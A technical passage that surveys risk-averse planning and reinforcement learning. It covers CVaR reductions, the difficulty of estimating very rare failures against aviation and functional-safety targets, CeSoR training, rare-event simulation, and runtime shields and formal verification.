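For static CVaR, a proof that covers only stationary policies may not cover the best policy. In the earlier toll example with a gamble of +8 or −6, gambling only after paying the toll gives a CVaR of −9 at $\alpha = 0.5$. If the robot gambles with probability $q$ whether or not it paid the toll, its CVaR is $-10 - q$. So no policy that depends only on the current state, even a randomized one, gets above −10.

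Wang and colleagues cover policies that depend on the whole history. They consider optimized certainty equivalents, the family of risk measures with the form

$$\max_t\; \big\{\, t + E[u(G - t)] \,\big\}$$

The function $u$ determines the measure:

- $u(x) = -\max(-x, 0)/\alpha$ gives CVaR;
- $u(x) = (1 - e^{-\beta x})/\beta$ gives entropic risk;
- $u(x) = x - c\,x^2$ gives the mean minus $c$ times the variance.

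As in Bäuerle and Ott's method, the agent includes the remaining target in its state, and a risk-neutral algorithm can then solve the enlarged task. In the toll example, a target of −2 works. A robot that has paid the toll still needs 8 points. Its average shortfall is 7 if it gambles and 8 if it doesn't, so it gambles. A robot that paid nothing has already met the target, so it doesn't gamble.

The risk-neutral algorithm's guarantee carries over to static risk. Suppose the algorithm finds a target and a policy whose combined score is within 0.1 of the best possible. The policy's true risk score is its maximum combined score over all targets, so it is at least as high as this one and therefore within 0.1 of the best static risk. Wang and colleagues build two general algorithms on this reduction, one that explores optimistically and one that uses policy gradients. The strength of the guarantee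 depends on how well the algorithm performs on the enlarged task, which is harder to learn.

The same reduction could give tree search a guarantee for static CVaR. For each fixed target, the problem is risk-neutral, so the existing $n^{-1/2}$ result for ordinary tree search applies if the depth is finite and the other conditions hold. A planner could search with 20 targets and keep the best result, using 20 times the computation. *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that a tree search in which the agent records how often it has visited each state-action pair can reach any desired accuracy for another class of objectives. The paper leaves CVaR objectives to future work.

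Distributional dynamic programming can also use a tracked return. For each state and each amount collected so far, the planner computes the whole distribution of the remaining return. Working backwards, it adds the amount already collected to each action's possible returns and keeps the action whose resulting distribution scores best. This is valid only if a better distribution in one next state can never lower the score of the mixture over all next states. The average shortfall below a fixed target meets this condition because it is an average. CVaR fails it in the earlier example of a plan that reverses itself, where the gamble raised the CVaR at the choice but lowered it at the start. Tracking the return is therefore enough for CVaR only if the planner also fixes a target.

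A proof of convergence in the limit doesn't establish how good the current plan is. Users can judge that from the upper and lower bounds produced by the ERQDP method of Mirzanejad and colleagues, but computing these bounds requires known transition probabilities, which a planner with a learned model can only estimate.

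## Limits where failures must be very rare

To certify a large passenger aeroplane, regulators want each kind of catastrophic failure to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. In tests of risk-averse planners, the event to be avoided often has a probability of 1% or more. Lowering α is not enough to close that gap. The planner also has to estimate the risk from limited samples, learn from data that include the danger, and use a reward that accounts for the harm.

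### How rare, and how anyone could know

According to Sassofia (2024), a firm that teaches aviation regulations, CS-25, the European standard for large aeroplanes, limits the average probability of a catastrophic failure condition to $10^{-9}$ per flight hour. The standard's term for such failures is "extremely improbable", which Sassofia explains as not expected to occur during the operational life of all aeroplanes of the type. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the number from an overall aim of less than one accident in 10 million hours. If a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each can contribute at most a hundredth of that rate, or $10^{-9}$ per hour. The European regulator plans to apply the same limit to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

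Functional safety, the field that covers emergency stops and industrial control systems, uses similar numbers. Its basic standard, IEC 61508, has four levels. For a safety function that works continuously, the lowest requires fewer than $10^{-5}$ dangerous failures per hour and the highest fewer than $10^{-8}$.

Testing can confirm such rates only slowly. If a system fails with probability $p$ per trial, the chance of $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that still gives such a run a 5% chance satisfies

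$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

So $n$ trials without a failure support a 95% upper bound of about $3/n$. A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$.

| Rate to confirm, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 machines running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 18 minutes |
| $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
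| $10^{-7}$ | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| $10^{-9}$ | 3 billion | 342 years |

The trials also have to resemble real use, and an update that changes the policy restarts the count.

Aircraft engineers calculate a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour from the failure rates of parts and how backups are arranged, because establishing it by flying would take three billion hours. The FAA's guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, has a section on justifying the assumptions, data sources and techniques behind such analyses. Nobody knows how to do the same calculation for a trained network, which has no separate parts with known failure rates.

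Hazards are much more frequent in the planners' test tasks. Trinh and colleagues tested CATSO and PATSO on a task with a windy shortcut, where each windy cell carries a 2% chance of an accident. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Chow and colleagues put a guard in 20% of their maze episodes. In their driving task, the car in front has only a 0.2% chance of braking hard at each of its 20 decisions, but about 4% of the 30-second drives still contain an emergency stop, or nearly five per hour of driving.

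PATSO had no catastrophes in four of its five tasks. Each of these results comes from 50 searches, with 200 runs to test the recommendation from each search. Even if none of the 50 recommendations was dangerous, about 6% of searches could still produce a dangerous one. The upper bound would be 0.03% per run if the 10,000 runs were independent, but all the runs of one search test the same recommendation.

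### When one sample decides

With 100 simulated trips and α = 0.01, the estimated CVaR is the return of the worst trip. Suppose the fast route returns 10 but has a 0.5% chance of an accident that returns −60. Its true CVaR at 1% is −25. In 61% of searches, none of the 100 trips has an accident and the estimate is 10. In the rest it is −60, so the estimate is always off by 35. A robot that uses this estimate to choose between the fast route and a safe route that returns 8 will take the fast route in most searches and the safe one in the others, depending only on whether the simulated trips happened to include an accident.

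About 10,000 trips would bring the standard error down to 5 points. The number of simulations required grows quickly as accidents become rarer. A planner needs about $10^{11}$ ordinary simulations to estimate a probability of $10^{-9}$ to within 10%.

*RAP* (Nishimura, Mercat and colleagues, 2022) shows the effect in motion planning. A simulated robot drives down a street while a pedestrian crosses, either slowly or quickly with equal probability. The planner draws possible paths for the pedestrian from a learned predictor and chooses the robot's acceleration by CVaR at 5%. With fewer than 16 samples, it underestimated the risk of collision, kept the robot too close to its preferred speed and produced significantly more dangerous trajectories, even though the event it was missing had a probability of one half.

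### Search finds the risks it has underestimated

Errors in the estimates matter more when a planner picks the action with the best score than when it chooses at random, because picking the best score tends to favor actions whose risk was underestimated. Suppose each of 100 actions fails 2% of the time and the search tries each one 50 times. The chance that an action shows no failure is $0.98^{50}$, or 36%, so about 36 actions look safe. The search picks one of them and estimates its risk as zero.

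If one of the 100 actions is replaced with one that never fails, a search that breaks ties at random picks the safe action less than 3% of the time. If the other actions have slightly higher returns when they succeed, the search almost never picks the safe one. More simulation helps, but rarer failures require more of it. After 500 tries each, hardly any of the actions with a 2% risk still have no recorded failures. For a risk of 1 in 10,000, equally reliable screening takes about 100,000 tries per action.

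A designer can allow for the selection by raising the 95% bound after $n$ failure-free trials from $3/n$ to about $7.6/n$, so that it holds for all 100 actions together. The planner can also retest the chosen action with fresh simulations, which gives an unbiased estimate of its risk in the model.

### Checking learned distributions against the environment

A planner that reads CVaR from a learned return distribution doesn't need to sample the accident during the search, but it then depends on the network's tail. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, tested such tails in three simplified Atari games, using the distributions that QR-DQN, C51 and IQN had learned. The audit had three steps:

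1. In each state, compare the learned distributions of the two actions with the highest means. They imply a trade-off in risk if neither action is at least as good as the other at every quantile.
2. Restart the game from saved copies of the state, 2,000 times for each action, and record the real returns.
3. Reject the implied trade-off if it is larger than the real returns could plausibly produce.

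In the 2% of states where QR-DQN's distributions implied the largest trade-offs, Prasad rejected 84% of those trade-offs in two games and 66% in the third. The restarts confirmed a trade-off in none of the 735 states. When Prasad randomly shuffled the learned figures among the states, the rejection rate in the top group was about the same, 81% compared with 79%, so the figures gave no useful information about where the risk lay. Combining several networks, training for risk and recalibrating the distributions didn't fix the problem.

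The audit can detect real risk. In a corridor where the agent saw the size of every gamble in advance, it confirmed every real trade-off, and the action with the higher learned CVaR was the safer one at least 99% of the time. The games apparently had no real trade-offs large enough to detect, so the errors there were false alarms rather than missed dangers. A planner that acts on false alarms still makes poor choices. Where the implied trade-offs were largest, following the learned CVaR gave results ranging from helpful to significantly worse than chance. Prasad doesn't claim that the findings carry over to learned models of the environment, and nobody has published such an audit of RiskZero.

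Even 2,000 restarts would usually miss an accident with a probability of 1 in 10,000. In Prasad's first attempt, copying the game's state also copied its random-number generator, so every restart played out the same future. Two thousand identical trips without an accident seem to support an upper bound of 0.15% on the accident probability, but they contain no more information than one trip.

### Events nobody has recorded

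Suppose a fleet has logged 100,000 hours, and a bridge on its route closes without warning once in a million hours. There is a 90% chance that the log contains no such closure. A model trained on such a log has no state for a closed bridge, so its return distribution omits that outcome, and changing α cannot add it. Sun and colleagues describe this problem in driving, where systems trained on expert demonstrations tend to make unsafe decisions in situations the demonstrations don't cover.

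The Good–Turing rule estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind as the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. If 10,000 logged hours contain 30 kinds of incident that occurred only once, the fleet should encounter a new kind about once every 330 hours. The rule doesn't predict what the incident will be or how much damage it will do. Adding the same allowance for unknown incidents to every route would hardly change how the routes rank, so the allowance has to be larger where the agent has less experience. Disagreement within an ensemble can partly indicate where experience is lacking, but it misses rare outcomes of familiar actions.

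### Harms the reward leaves out

A risk measure depends only on returns. Suppose the safe route, which always returns 8, runs along a pavement, and the robot knocks somebody over once in 1,000 trips. If the designer set no penalty for this injury, the return is still 8 on those trips, so the route's mean, its CVaR at every α and its worst case are all 8.

If the reward omits injuries to pedestrians, caution can make those injuries more likely. Suppose the fast route, with its 2% chance of losing the robot and average return of 8.6, endangers nobody else. A risk-neutral robot takes it. At α = 0.05 the fast route scores −18, so a cautious robot takes the pavement instead, which protects the robot but endangers pedestrians. Only the designer can correct this, by adding the injury to the reward or forbidding the pavement.

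### Training on the worst few episodes

Rare failures also make risk-averse agents hard to train. A standard policy-gradient method for CVaR runs a batch of episodes, keeps the fraction α with the lowest returns, and adjusts the policy to improve returns on those episodes. Greenberg and colleagues used batches of 400, so at α = 0.01 the agent would learn from only four episodes per batch.

Training only on the worst 5% of episodes can discard the ones worth copying. In one maze experiment, the agent loses a point per step, up to 32 points, and gains 16 for reaching the goal. The short path passes a guard who may impose a penalty averaging 32 points. The long path avoids the guard and has the best CVaR at the 5% level. During training, the agent took the long path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but it never learned from them because none was ever among the worst 5%.

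Learning then almost stopped. The method weights each retained episode by how far its return lies below the α-quantile. In most updates, all the worst episodes had run out of time with the same return of −32, so every weight was zero. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success" and prove that it can last. If the lowest 25% of returns are all equal, an agent with α = 0.05 and batches of 400 episodes has less than a 1 in 10 million chance of escaping it within a million updates.

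Their remedy, CeSoR, separates the choice of conditions from the choice of episodes to learn from:

- The agent starts with α = 1 and lowers it gradually, reaching the intended level after 80% of training. Early on it therefore learns from successful episodes too.
- A sampler finds out which conditions lead to bad returns, such as a guard who charges a lot, and produces them more often. Each episode gets a weight that corrects for this.

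In the maze, the agent learned the long path only when CeSoR combined the gradual schedule with the sampler. With the schedule alone it learned the short path, and with the sampler alone it continued to overlook the long one. In the driving task at α = 0.01, CeSoR reduced the CVaR of cost by 28% compared with the other methods and avoided the rare accidents that the risk-neutral driver had.

CeSoR requires some control over the training conditions, which a designer has in a simulator but only partly on a road. Greenberg and colleagues also limit the correcting weights to between 1/5 and 5. An event that the sampler makes 100 times as frequent should get a weight of 1/100, but the limit raises this to 1/5, which is 20 times too high. In this case the error is on the side of caution, but the result is no longer the CVaR at the stated α. CeSoR works only with policy gradients, although Greenberg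 and colleagues report similar problems in distributional methods.

A later paper, *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, addresses the waste of data differently. It builds the cautious policy partly from a risk-neutral one, so that every episode can contribute to learning.

### Simulating rare events on purpose

CeSoR's sampler is a form of importance sampling, so it can also measure a small risk with far fewer simulated trips. Suppose an accident happens on 1 in 10,000 trips. Ordinary simulation needs about a million trips to estimate that probability to within 10%. If the simulator produces the accident in a tenth of trips and counts each accident as a thousandth of one, 900 trips are enough.

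The weight of a thousandth is the true probability divided by the simulated one, so the designer has to know the true probability of the conditions that cause the accident. If ice is ten times as common as the designer believes, the estimate will be ten times too low, however precise it looks. Importance sampling can also miss a second cause, because a simulator that concentrates on icy nights may hardly ever produce the hot afternoon on which the brakes overheat.

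Another kind of rare-event simulation, called splitting, breaks the path to disaster into stages. Suppose 1 trip in 100 leads to a near miss, 1 near miss in 100 to a collision, and 1 collision in 100 to a serious injury, so that one trip in a million ends in serious injury. The simulator can estimate the probability of each stage separately by restarting from saved near misses and saved collisions. About 10,000 runs per stage give an error of roughly 17%. Ordinary simulation would need over 30 million trips to be as accurate. Splitting works only if disasters develop through recognisable stages and the simulator models collisions accurately, and collisions are where real data are scarcest.

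Nishimura and colleagues move the extra sampling from driving time to training time. They train an additional network that shifts the predictions towards pedestrian movements that would endanger the robot's planned path. It learns to shift them until the plain average cost equals the CVaR under the original predictions, with a heavier penalty for underestimating the risk than for overestimating it. An ordinary risk-neutral planner can then use the shifted predictions. For a test with pedestrians who walked 25% more slowly than in training, Nishimura and colleagues report these collision costs, where lower is better:

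| Planner | 64 samples | 1 sample |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR at 5%, original predictions | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Risk-neutral, shifted predictions | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Shifting the predictions clearly helps with one sample, but with 64 samples the difference is within the margin of error. The network still has to learn the shift from samples of the original predictor, so its predictions will miss any danger that never appears in those samples. On recorded traffic, the method slightly underestimated the risk at its most cautious setting, and Nishimura and colleagues warn that it may be inadequate for extremely rare catastrophes.

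### Constraints, shields and proofs

A hard constraint, such as the limit on failure probability in RAlph (Brázdil and colleagues), keeps the planner from exceeding a set level of risk, however large the reward. *Chance-Constrained POMDP Planning with Learned Neural Network Surrogates* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) extends this kind of planning to agents that can't fully observe their situation, and replaces compute-heavy simulations or hand-written rules with learned networks.

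A limit on the probability of failure is only as reliable as the estimate of that probability. After a million simulated trips, a route that fails once in 10 million and one that fails once in a billion will most likely both show no failures. A network trained on those trips has no evidence to tell the routes apart, so a limit of $10^{-9}$ has no practical effect. Forbidding the ice outright avoids the need to estimate a probability, but it requires a sensor that recognises ice and another route to the customer.

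A runtime shield is a separate program that checks the planner's decisions while the robot operates. One common design works as follows:

1. The planner proposes an action.
2. The shield simulates this action, followed by a simple backup such as braking to a halt.
3. If the backup would still end safely, the robot carries out the proposed action. Otherwise it starts the backup at once.

If the robot starts in a state from which it can stop safely, the shield preserves that ability after every step, whatever the planner proposes. Safety then depends on the shield's braking model and sensors being right, rather than on the planner's estimate of the tail. It also requires a safe backup, such as stopping, which is usually possible for a robot but not for an aircraft in flight.

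A shield also makes strict targets easier to test. Suppose the planner proposes something dangerous once in 10,000 hours and the shield misses one such proposal in 1,000. If the two fail independently, an accident happens once in 10 million hours. By the $3/n$ rule, confirming both figures takes 30,000 hours of planning without a dangerous proposal and 3,000 staged dangers without a miss, while confirming the combined rate directly takes 30 million hours without an accident. The weak point is the assumption of independence. If 1% of the dangerous proposals come from a sensor fault that also keeps the shield from detecting them, the accident rate is at least one in a million hours, ten times the target.

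In aviation, the fail-safe principle in CS-25, as Sassofia describes it, requires designers to assume that any single element can fail during any flight, however unlikely that is. By that standard, an aircraft with a learned planner would have to survive the planner's worst decision, and the designer would have to provide a backup even if the planner had a good CVaR score.

Formal verification goes further and proves that a property holds in every state of a mathematical model, including states that no test has reached. Such a proof is much easier for a small shield than for a large network. For example, a robot moving at speed $v$ that can brake at a rate $b$ needs a distance of $v^2/(2b)$ to stop. If the shield always starts braking at least that far from a stationary obstacle, the robot will never hit it, and one can prove this for all speeds at once. At 2 metres per second and a braking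 rate of 1 metre per second squared, the distance is 2 metres. On ice, where the rate may be only 0.25, it is 8 metres. If the shield assumes a rate of 1 and starts braking 2 metres away, the robot will hit the obstacle on ice, although the proof remains correct under its assumption.

### Evidence from use

*RiskZero*, Zhang and colleagues, and Trinh and colleagues all ran their experiments in simulated environments. Nishimura and colleagues used recordings of real traffic, but point out that such recordings limit how accurately they can measure safety. None of these papers reports a field trial or commercial deployment, so their benchmark scores are not evidence that anyone relies on the methods in practice.

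They also don't test tail-risk planning in language-model agents, which act by writing text and sending commands to software. Such an agent would need a model that predicts what a command will do, including the rare command that deletes the wrong records, and a reward that penalizes the damage.
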